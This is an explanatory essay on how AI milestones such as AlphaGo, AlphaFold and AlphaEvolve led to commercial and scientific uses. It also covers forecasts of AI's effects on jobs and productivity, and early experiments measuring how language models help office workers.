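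AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) using fewer individual multiplications. The method taught in school needs 100 multiplications for a 4 × 5 matrix and a 5 × 5 one. People had reduced this to 80, and AlphaTensor reduced it to 76, as Fawzi, Balog and colleagues report in *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (2022). They also used it to design algorithms for two particular chips, and report that these multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster than the usual algorithms. *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication* gives a median speedup of 8.5% for one chip and 10.3% for the other. Fawzi and colleagues don't mention the algorithms being in regular use. Researchers in Austria soon improved on another of AlphaTensor's records, as SciLogs describes in *How Gamified AI Outperforms Humans and Previous Algorithms in Multiplying Matrices*.

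### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

Hassabis fairly calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. A network suggests steps, a tree search explores them, and the proofs that Lean accepts become training material. Lean's checker does the job that the rules and the final result do in Go. In 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry program solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that they took far longer than the contest allows. General models working in ordinary language have since won gold. Hassabis credits AlphaProof with laying the foundation for such models, but names no customer for AlphaProof itself.

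AlphaEvolve has found many more uses. The user supplies a working program and a script that scores it. Gemini models suggest changes to the code, the script scores each new version, and the best versions go into the instructions for the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that a scheduling rule found this way had been recovering 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity for over a year. A 0.7% saving is worth $70 million for every $10 billion spent on computing. AlphaEvolve also made one operation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. The operation must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that.

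A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing Google's machine-learning chips. In July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes early users, including a logistics company that improved its warehouse routes by 10.4% and a payments company that doubled the training speed of a model. Google and its customers produced these figures and chose which projects to publicise, so typical results may be less impressive.

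AlphaEvolve draws less on AlphaGo than its name suggests. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve, which uses general language models that can already program, with AlphaTensor, which used a specially designed network trained by reinforcement learning. AlphaEvolve does not play against itself, and programmers were using its basic method, evolutionary search, long before AlphaGo.

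### What these problems have in common with games

All six systems had an automatic score and a cheap way to try many options.

| System | Source of the score | Best-documented result | Regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | Predicted energy use | About 30% less cooling energy | Several Google data centres |
| MuZero for video | Picture quality within a size limit | 4% less data | Part of YouTube's traffic |
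| AlphaTensor | Number of multiplications, or speed on a chip | 76 multiplications instead of 80 | None reported |
| AlphaDev | Correctness and speed on test inputs | 1.7% faster on long sequences, up to 70% on short ones | A standard C++ library |
| AlphaProof | Lean's proof checker | Four of six olympiad problems | None reported outside research |
| AlphaEvolve | The user's scoring script | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | Google and its cloud customers |

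Rawat's survey covers industrial reinforcement learning more widely, including many systems unconnected to DeepMind. Companies use reinforcement learning to recommend videos, bid for advertising space, send drivers to passengers and order stock. It typically improves on existing methods by 1 or 2%. Almost every confirmed case comes from a handful of very large technology companies, which make enough decisions for a small percentage gain to be worth a lot of money. The learning program usually controls a narrow part of a system that people designed, such as the parameters of a bidding rule.

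Rawat found no confirmed use in healthcare and only tests on historical data in finance. Programs in finance still lack the unlimited practice that Gerald Tesauro could give his backgammon program. One of the better field experiments took place in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory. A Chinese budget hotel chain used reinforcement learning to help set discounts at five hotels in Shanghai, and revenue per available room rose by 11.8% relative to a weighted mix of similar hotels.

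### From Dota 2 to chatbots

Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect through language models. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which it had published in 2017. After each batch of play, PPO makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely. For each action it tries to increase

min(*rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*)

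where *A* is how much better than expected the action turned out, *r* is its new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps *r* within the limits shown. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a successful action had a probability of 10%. The formula gives no further credit for raising it above 12% in that round, so a few lucky games can't ruin a strategy that took months to learn.

Unlike a game, a conversation has no score, so OpenAI trained its language models using a score learned from people's judgements. For its InstructGPT models of 2022, people first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked alternative answers, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI then used PPO to train the language model to write answers that the reward model rated highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. OpenAI used the same method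 for ChatGPT, as Rawat recounts.

PPO is probably the most valuable thing that any of the game-playing programs shared with a commercial product. But OpenAI had already tested it on Atari games and simulated robots, so it did not come from the Dota project, which mainly showed that it worked on a huge scale. PPO was also replaceable. In 2023 researchers published a simpler method, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on the same kind of rankings without PPO or a separate reward model. And most of a chatbot's knowledge comes from its earlier training on text.

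From 2024, laboratories also used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the method in detail in January 2025. Its model wrote several solutions to each mathematics or programming problem, and software checked the answers. Training then made solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. One version, trained without worked examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on problems from an American mathematics competition.

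Like AlphaGo Zero, DeepSeek's model improved through practice with a reliable automatic score. But it started as a language model that had already learned from vast amounts of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. DeepSeek also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's but gave it up, because text can continue in far more ways than a game and the company could not train a good enough value network.

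### AlphaFold

The best-known item on Hassabis's list is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It compares the sequence with those of related proteins. Positions that tend to change together during evolution are probably close to each other in the folded protein. A neural network combines many such clues to estimate where each atom is and how accurate each part of the prediction is likely to be.

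DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on protein structures from a public archive of about 170,000, which laboratories had measured over several decades. It also trained the network on some of the network's own confident predictions. DeepMind did not use self-play or tree search. Attention, a central component of the network, became prominent in 2017 through Google's research on translation. AlphaFold 2's technique is closer to that of AlexNet, which also learned from a large collection of labelled examples, than to that of AlphaGo.

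AlphaGo's contribution to AlphaFold was organisational. DeepMind started the project in 2016, soon after the match, and Hassabis says the victory convinced him the technology was ready for science. DeepMind also had skilled engineers, plenty of computing power and an owner willing to pay for long projects. It would probably have worked on proteins eventually without AlphaGo, but perhaps later or with fewer people. AlphaGo influenced the other scientific tools on the list to varying degrees. The connection is especially weak for DeepMind's "co-scientist", in which several AI agents debate hypotheses.

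In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and scientists regard scores above 90 as roughly comparable with laboratory measurements. Biologists already spent months and large sums determining such structures, and the contest's tasks were new to every entrant, so it was much better evidence of usefulness than a Go match. DeepMind has since published free predictions for about 200 million proteins, and Hassabis says that more than 3 million researchers use the database. He and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

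AlphaFold's effect on medicines is much less certain. Some early laboratory evidence is encouraging. In 2024 Jiankun Lyu and colleagues used computers to select compounds that might bind to two human proteins, once from AlphaFold's predicted structures and once from measured ones, and the success rates in tests were similar. But finding a compound that binds is an early step. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials fail, mostly because they don't help patients enough or because they cause harm, and knowing a protein's shape does little to predict either. New drugs also commonly take ten years or more to develop, so it is too early to expect many approvals from a tool released in 2021.

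Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company Alphabet set up in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis in 2024. The two drug companies paid $82.5 million upfront and promised nearly $3 billion more if the work succeeds. In January 2025, Hassabis hoped to have one of Isomorphic's drugs in human trials by the end of the year, but a year later he was aiming for the end of 2026.

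### Money, people and state plans

Google bought DeepMind in early 2014, before AlphaGo made it famous, for more than $500 million, according to RenewEconomy's *Google's DeepMind AI reduces data centre cooling bill by 40%*. Business Insider's *Google is using DeepMind's AI to slash its enormous electricity bill* says that DeepMind had made no money for Google before the cooling project. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of about £477 million in 2019 and a first profit, of about £44 million, in 2020. Its income came from other Alphabet companies, so the profit does not show that outside customers were buying its work. OpenAI, which later became DeepMind's most important rival, began three months before the Lee match.

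The game projects also trained people who later built commercial systems. Noam Brown, who worked on the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus, joined OpenAI and helped develop its first reasoning model. Jakub Pachocki led research on OpenAI Five and became the company's chief scientist in 2024. Ioannis Antonoglou, one of AlphaGo's developers, co-founded Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion in 2025. All three were already strong researchers who might have done similar work anyway, but working on games gave them experience training very large systems with reinforcement learning.

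AlphaGo's influence on governments was greatest in Asia, where Go is most popular. When South Korea announced its trillion-won programme, its president said the country was lucky to have learned how important AI was before it was too late. In July 2017, two months after Ke Jie's defeat, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to build a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan a year. Two professors who had advised the government told *The New York Times* that Lee's defeat was a kind of Sputnik moment for China, referring to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending more on science.

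The Chinese government had already made AI a priority of a national internet programme in 2015, so AlphaGo was not the only cause of China's plan. The money also went largely to technologies other than AlphaGo's. The research firm CB Insights estimated that Chinese companies received 48% of the world's investment in AI start-ups in 2017, up from about 11% the year before. Some of the largest sums went to face-recognition companies such as SenseTime and Megvii, whose products came from the line of research that AlexNet had made famous. AlphaGo may have persuaded officials and investors that AI mattered, but it did not determine which kinds of AI would make money.

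### What happened to Go and chess professionals

In February 2017 an update to Leela gave the public its first access to a Go program stronger than any professional. Players began to train with it and its successors, but could not use them during matches. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses this change to study how people learn from AI. It analyses 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in games from 2015 to 2019.

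For each of a player's first 15 moves in a game, the study compared the chance of winning after that move with the chance after the best move found by a later program, Leela Zero. Before the release, the professionals' moves were worse by an average of 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Players also chose the program's top-rated move more often, which suggests that they had learned from it.

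Everyone gained access at about the same time, so the study has no comparison group known to have lacked it. Professionals had been improving slightly before 2017, but they improved much faster after the release. Players trained with Leela Zero, which the study also used to score their play, so they could have raised their scores by memorising its openings. An earlier version of the study, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), gives some evidence that they learned more than openings. Players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer serious errors per game, and their worst mistake was 4 to 7 percentage points smaller than before.

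Chess players had earlier received a weaker form of the same help from computers. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka compared players in Western Europe, who could buy chess computers from 1977, with Soviet players, who had to wait until 1989. The computers were not yet as good as the best humans, and they mainly helped weaker players and those with few people to practise against.

Paid play survived the arrival of superhuman programs. In 2020 the Korean Go professional Shin Jin-seo won about $920,000 in prizes, and Iyama Yuta of Japan won about $1.18 million, according to Choi and colleagues. Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying AI could not be defeated, but his colleagues continued to find sponsors. Chess also thrived, and Chess.com reached 100 million members in 2022. A phone can produce better moves than any professional for almost nothing, but sponsors and spectators pay for a contest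 between people, and organisers work hard to keep computers out.

Better moves did not increase the profession's income much either, since players compete for prizes of a fixed size. A company that pays for translations or payslips usually cares about the result, not who produced it. The survival of professional Go and chess is therefore weak evidence about whether people will keep jobs that machines learn to do better.

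## Attempts to forecast jobs and output from AI milestones, 2013 to 2024

Between 2013 and 2024, economists and AI researchers tried to predict which jobs AI would change and how much it would add to output. Many started from famous AI milestones of the time, including wins at games. Most of these forecasts are now old enough to check against what happened.

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers first judged whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used those judgements to train a statistical model, which estimated the probability of computerisation for 702 occupations. The model was based on characteristics they expected to make a job hard to automate, such as the need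 for dexterity, creativity or social skill. Their evidence of recent progress included Google's driverless cars and the use of Watson in cancer care.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied to Frey and Osborne in a 2016 OECD working paper that people with the same job title do different tasks. Using data on individual workers, they put the share of jobs at high risk at 9%. Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines could do, not how many people would lose their jobs, so the rise in US employment since 2013 doesn't show that they were wrong. Their ranking of occupations is easier to judge, and parts of it look backwards. They gave waiters a 94% chance of being automatable, and writers and application developers about 4% each, but language models have since become far better at writing and programming than any robot is at waiting tables.

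### From games to occupations

An exposure score estimates how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. In *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) built one using ten AI applications from a list kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Two of the ten were types of games (abstract strategy games, such as chess and Go, and real-time video games). The others included image recognition, translation and language modelling.

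For the occupations, they used O\*NET, a US government database that rates how much each job uses 52 human abilities, from deductive reasoning to physical strength. A survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, supplied the link between applications and abilities. The 2,000 respondents, 200 for each application, judged whether it could be used for each ability, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). The score for an occupation *k* is then

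*A*ⱼ = Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ

scoreₖ = Σⱼ *A*ⱼ*L*ⱼₖ*I*ⱼₖ / Σⱼ *L*ⱼₖ*I*ⱼₖ

where *x*ᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the link between application *i* and ability *j*. *L* is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation and *I* is how important it is.

Suppose a job uses only deductive reasoning and strength. If respondents give reasoning 0.5 for each of the ten applications, its exposure *A* is 5. Suppose strength has an exposure of 1. If the weight *L* × *I* is 0.6 for reasoning and 0.2 for strength, the job's score is (5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2)/0.8 = 4. A job with the weights swapped scores 2. Strategy games contribute 0.5 of the 5 points for reasoning, the same as translation.

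Dividing by the total weight keeps jobs from scoring high just because they need many abilities. Surgeons, for example, ranked third before the division and 387th of 774 occupations after it. Genetic counsellors came first and dancers last. The score doesn't distinguish jobs that AI might replace from jobs that it might help people do.

Games had much more influence on an earlier version of the score, which weighted each application by its recent progress. In *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2017), video games had the fastest measured progress, at 0.271, against 0.018 for strategy games and 0.013 for language modelling. Airline pilots, physicists and surgeons ranked as the most affected occupations, and telemarketers as the second least affected. In March 2023, Felten, Raj and Seamans recalculated their 2021 score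 using language modelling alone, in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, and telemarketers ranked first. Part of the change came from the method, because in the 2017 version computer science students and the researchers themselves linked applications to abilities.

The language-only score had a correlation of 0.979 with the 2021 original across all occupations, so removing nine of the ten applications, including both kinds of game, barely changed the overall pattern. Survey respondents had linked every application mainly to thinking and perception, so the score largely measures how much of a job consists of those things. It would therefore pick out nearly the same occupations after a breakthrough at Go as after one in translation.

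The weak step is assuming that an ability means the same in a machine as in a person. Someone who reasons well at Go can probably also learn to reason about a contract, but AlphaGo could not. The survey still counts AlphaGo's kind of skill towards the reasoning that lawyers do. Even for language models, the categories are too broad. *Follow the money* (2024) gives the example of "written expression", which covers both summarising, which AI already did well at the time, and creative writing, which it did less well.

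### Tolan's map of benchmarks

Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, made a more detailed map, linking 328 AI benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 59 work tasks and 119 occupations. Six researchers marked the abilities each task requires, and a link counted if at least two agreed. Writing an email, for example, requires comprehension and communication, while carrying heavy loads requires movement, navigation and attention.

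Tolan and colleagues accept that no job in their data requires playing chess, Go or poker. They argue that a program needs memory, learning and planning to play these games well, and that some jobs need these abilities too. This argument has the same weak step, because planning a sequence of Go moves may have little in common with planning a building project.

Their map also measured research activity instead of progress, by counting documents about each benchmark in an archive of AI news and papers. Go received about 17% of the mentions in an average year between 2009 and 2018, compared with 3% for ImageNet. Go's share did not rise over the decade, despite AlphaGo, so the search may have counted uses of the ordinary English word "go".

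Tolan and colleagues ranked doctors, teachers and office clerks as more exposed than cleaners and waiters, broadly as in the 2021 score. But when they compared their ranking with three others, including an earlier one by Felten's team, every correlation was below 0.5.

### How the exposure scores have fared

Both maps ranked educated office workers as more exposed to AI than manual workers, which fits what language models turned out to be good at. The maps were less useful for predicting employment. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, a study of US job advertisements by David Autor and three co-authors, used the Felten score and two others. It found that workplaces with more exposed jobs cut their hiring for non-AI positions, but it found no detectable link between exposure and employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Its data ended before ChatGPT was released. Eckhardt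 and Goldschlag's *AI and Jobs* (2025) still used the Felten score to look for signs of upheaval.

Other researchers have assessed tasks directly instead of human abilities. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a team led by OpenAI had people and a language model judge whether access to such a model would at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. The team estimated that a language model alone would affect more than half the tasks in only 1.8% of US jobs, but that likely future software built around it would raise the figure to almost 50%. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) notes that these scores reflect a 2023 model and an American list of occupations.

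Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, object that exposure scores contain no evidence of AI performance. They had a language model write practical exams for job tasks in business, computing and management, but only 149 of the 2,058 tasks could be examined without giving the tested model files or tools. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to grade AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

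Simulating the work shows that human skills help to identify jobs that AI will affect somewhat, but hardly help to identify those it will affect most. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), ten basic O\*NET skills explained 72% of the variation between occupations in at least moderate exposure, but only 8.5% of the variation in high exposure. The latter figure was 53% when the researchers used a scoring guide instead of simulations.

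### What AI researchers expected

In May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 people, about a fifth of those invited. At least 24 respondents considered each milestone. Each date below is the year by which respondents, taken together, gave a milestone a 50% chance of being feasible.

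| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019, though not in a tournament |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players in 2019, but fell short of the champion |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Achieved on a standard set of 57 games in 2020 |
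| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Missed |
| Write a high-school essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT could do this by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | A few driverless trucks have carried freight in Texas since 2025 |
| Work as a retail salesperson | 2031 | Not yet due |
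| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not yet due |

The forecasts for poker and video games were usually accurate to within about five years. The forecast for the Putnam contest was 25 years too late, and the one for laundry was too early. Researchers expected machines to replace shop assistants nearly two decades before matching the best mathematics students. Moravec's paradox suggests the opposite order, which has so far been more accurate.

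Researchers were still cautious about mathematics seven years later. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. That would be about 2050, the date respondents to the earlier survey had given for the Putnam contest. When asked which occupations machines would take over last, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics.

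Forecasts about jobs depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but for every *occupation* the same chance was 122 years away. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In 2023 the gap was still about 70 years, with forecasts of 2047 and 2116. The researchers could not explain it, but suggested that some respondents may have been thinking about adoption even though the question asked only about feasibility. Respondents also forecast earlier dates when asked to name a year for a given probability than when asked to give a probability for a given year.

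Milestones may have had a stronger effect on the public. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who recruited non-experts through an online article about Libratus, the poker program. Their median date for human-level AI was 2039, compared with 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for robotics experts. Walsh did not survey similar people who had not read the article, so the poker win may not explain the difference. The earlier date is also not necessarily wrong, since experts have moved towards it. Their forecast date for AI doing all tasks was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than it had been a year before.

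### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and both periods have now passed.

Hospitals have hired more radiologists. Steve Lohr reported in *The New York Times* that the Mayo Clinic had over 400 in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* the same year that US training programmes were offering a record number of places, and that average pay had risen 48% since 2015, to about $520,000. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

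There is now good evidence that AI helps with the narrower task of image analysis. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the screening programme. For half of about 106,000 women, software first rated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas. This approach detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual method, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that the approach reduced reading work by 44%.

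A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial does not show that AI can work alone. Interpreting images is also only part of the job, taking up about 36% of radiologists' time in a study of hospitals in Vancouver. If AI cut that work by 44%, it would save about 16% of their time, which growing demand for scans could easily fill. Hinton wrongly extended a forecast about one task to a whole occupation.

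### Why output can lag behind capability

A technology can do valuable work for years before the effect appears in national output. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US output per hour had been growing by about 1.5% a year since 1973. Growth rose to nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, then slowed again. Some of the increase came from better and cheaper computers, and some from industries that used them heavily, such as retail and wholesale trade.

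In 1990, Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, had used the history of electric motors to propose an explanation for the delay. Steam-powered factories used one large engine to turn shafts and belts that drove every machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes required new factories, so the main rise in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, although power stations had opened in the early 1880s.

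Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a week, and their firm moves 10 of them to redesigning its processes. Official statistics do not count the new processes as output, so they show 90 units from 100 workers, a 10% fall in productivity. If the redesign later allows all 100 workers to make 115 units, measured productivity rises 28% from its low point. The statistics overstate both the fall and the later improvement, because the redesign work was output when it was done and part of the later rise is a return on it. The three economists estimated that counting such investments related to computer hardware and software would make US total factor productivity 15.9% higher than the official level at the end of 2017.

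Under this theory, a lag can excuse any disappointing result. In national statistics, a technology that needs ten more years looks much like one that will never work, since both involve heavy spending and little extra output. The difference should be visible inside firms. If the technology is only delayed, customers should keep using the product after the trial period and pay for more of it, and firms that have finished reorganising should do better than similar firms that have not. Neither should happen if the technology has failed.

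By this test, driverless taxis were a case of lag, because rides kept increasing after Waymo opened to the public in 2020. Watson for Oncology was a failure, because it gradually lost customers. Anyone who predicts a lag should say in advance how long it will last, because otherwise the prediction can never be proved wrong.

### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on US productivity over ten years with a calculation based on Hulten's theorem. None of his inputs came from a contest or benchmark.

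| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | *GPTs are GPTs* |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of the cost of computer vision |
| Labour cost saved on each task | 27% | Average of two experiments, which found 14% and 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 53.5% | Industry data |

Multiplying the four numbers gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu lowered the ten-year figure to about 0.53% to account for tasks that are harder than those in the experiments because they depend on context and have no clear measure of success.

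Critics argue that Acemoglu left out new products and faster research, and they also dispute his inputs. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. His estimate that 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating is especially doubtful for language models. It came from vision systems that a firm might have to build for its own use, whereas millions of customers share the cost of developing a language model. If 80% of exposed tasks were worth automating, Acemoglu's other inputs would give 2.3% over ten years. The savings of 14% and 40% also came from experiments with early language models, and better ones may save more.

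The ten-year forecast period ends in 2034. Acemoglu's figure is too small to identify in annual productivity data because ordinary fluctuations are many times larger. Aghion and Bunel's median estimate would be much easier to see, since it would raise productivity by about 7% over the decade.

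## Language models at work, 2020 to 2026

The experiments that Acemoglu relied on tested language models. Unlike a game program, a language model can do many kinds of work. People can use it through a website by giving it instructions in ordinary language.

### One model for many tasks

A language model learns to continue text. At each point in a training passage it gives every possible next word a probability, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce

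loss = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came at position *t*, and *n* is the number of words. If that probability rises from 25% to 50%, the word's contribution to the sum falls from 1.39 to 0.69. Continuing a contract, a recipe or a computer program well takes some knowledge of law, cooking or programming, so this single score trains a wide range of skills.

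OpenAI first tried to build general-purpose agents through games. Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at the company, writes in *The Second Half* (2025) that OpenAI built a standard collection of practice environments and then tried to turn the internet into another environment. Its programs mastered Dota 2, but what they learned in one environment did not carry over to others, and they never came close to using a web browser competently. According to Yao, they lacked the prior knowledge that training on text later supplied. Even with that training, Yao's early agent, built on the language model GPT-2, needed millions of steps to learn one text adventure and could not then play a new one. Yao thinks agents began to generalise when they could also write out their reasoning before acting.

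In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and showed that a user could give it a new task by typing a few examples. Suppose the user types three customer complaints, each followed by the name of the department that should handle it, and then a fourth complaint with no department. GPT-3 continues the text with the most likely next words, which here name the right department, so it sorts the complaint although nobody trained it for that job. Its weights don't change, and the next user can give it sentences to translate. It did some tasks badly. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but got only about 80% of three-digit sums and 10% of five-digit sums right.

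GPT-3's flexibility was a better sign of its economic usefulness than any of its benchmark scores. AlexNet and AlphaZero needed further training for each new use, but people could test a new use of GPT-3 in minutes. By March 2021, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications that used it.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, added training on people's preferences and a free website. The bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users within about two months. It also had several of the six features that AlphaGo lacked. Companies already paid for writing, programming and customer service, a short answer cost very little to produce, and users needed only a browser. Its main weakness was that it stated false things fluently, so its usefulness depended on how easily users could spot the errors.

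### The bar exam

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that its next model, GPT-4, had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Its previous model had scored around the bottom 10%. Many people took this as a sign that AI was about to replace lawyers.

The legal scholar Eric Martínez later checked the percentile. It appeared to be based on a comparison with people who sat the exam in February, who scored worse than usual because many had failed it the previous July. Compared with July's test takers, the same score was below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was around the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays, the part most like a lawyer's writing, the score was around the 15th percentile among those who passed.

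Even a correct exam percentile would have been weak evidence about legal work. Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz tested GPT-4's usefulness more directly by giving law students realistic assignments, such as drafting a contract, to complete with or without it. GPT-4 improved the quality of the work only slightly and inconsistently, but it cut the time by about 12% to 32%, depending on the assignment. It was therefore useful for legal work, but an employer could not have predicted from the exam result how much time it would save, or on which assignments.

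### Experiments with office workers in 2023

Three experiments published in 2023 provided the first good measurements of how language models helped people at work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company whose customer-support agents used a tool built on GPT-3 that suggested replies during live chats. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang tested ChatGPT on short writing tasks, such as press releases. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with staff of the Boston Consulting Group.

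| Work | People | Comparison | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 5,179 agents | Agents who had the tool against those still waiting for it | 14% more problems solved per hour |
| Writing | 453 professionals with degrees | Random assignment | 40% less time, 18% higher quality |
| Consulting | 758 consultants | Random assignment | 12% more tasks finished, each 25% faster, with 40% higher quality |

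The customer-support result is the smallest of the three but the most informative about deployment, because the support agents did their normal jobs for real customers over several months. New and less skilled agents solved 34% more problems per hour, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. The tool had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so it probably helped newcomers adopt the best agents' habits.

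Noy and Zhang's writing tasks took 20 to 30 minutes and came with all the information the writer needed. At work, people often spend much of their time finding out what the reader wants or what the facts are, and ChatGPT could save little of that time.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also gave consultants a problem they had chosen because GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The spreadsheet pointed to one answer, but interview notes showed that another was correct. Consultants working without AI were right 84% of the time, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. To the consultants, the problem looked similar to the tasks on which GPT-4 had helped them a lot, so they had little warning that they should distrust it.

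### Do better models help people more?

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Ali Merali of Yale University tested whether people become more productive as language models improve. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did jobs such as evaluating vendor contracts or making slides. Each had access to one of 13 language models or to none. A job took about 26 minutes and paid $15, or $30 if an experienced professional graded the result at least 5 out of 7.

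Each year of progress in the models cut the time per job by about 8%. Merali attributes 56% of this improvement to more computing power in training and the rest to better methods. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 6.3% cut in time. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase, roughly the growth between GPT-2 in 2019 and the leading models of 2025, would cut the time by 23%, a worthwhile saving but a small one for so much more compute.

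Access to any model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91. Newer models did not raise it further, even though the work models produced on their own improved with more compute. Merali attributes this to people stopping once the work seems good enough. But the average grade was still well below the 5 that earned a bonus, so many participants had a financial reason to keep going. They may not have recognised the model's better work, or may have made it worse by editing it.

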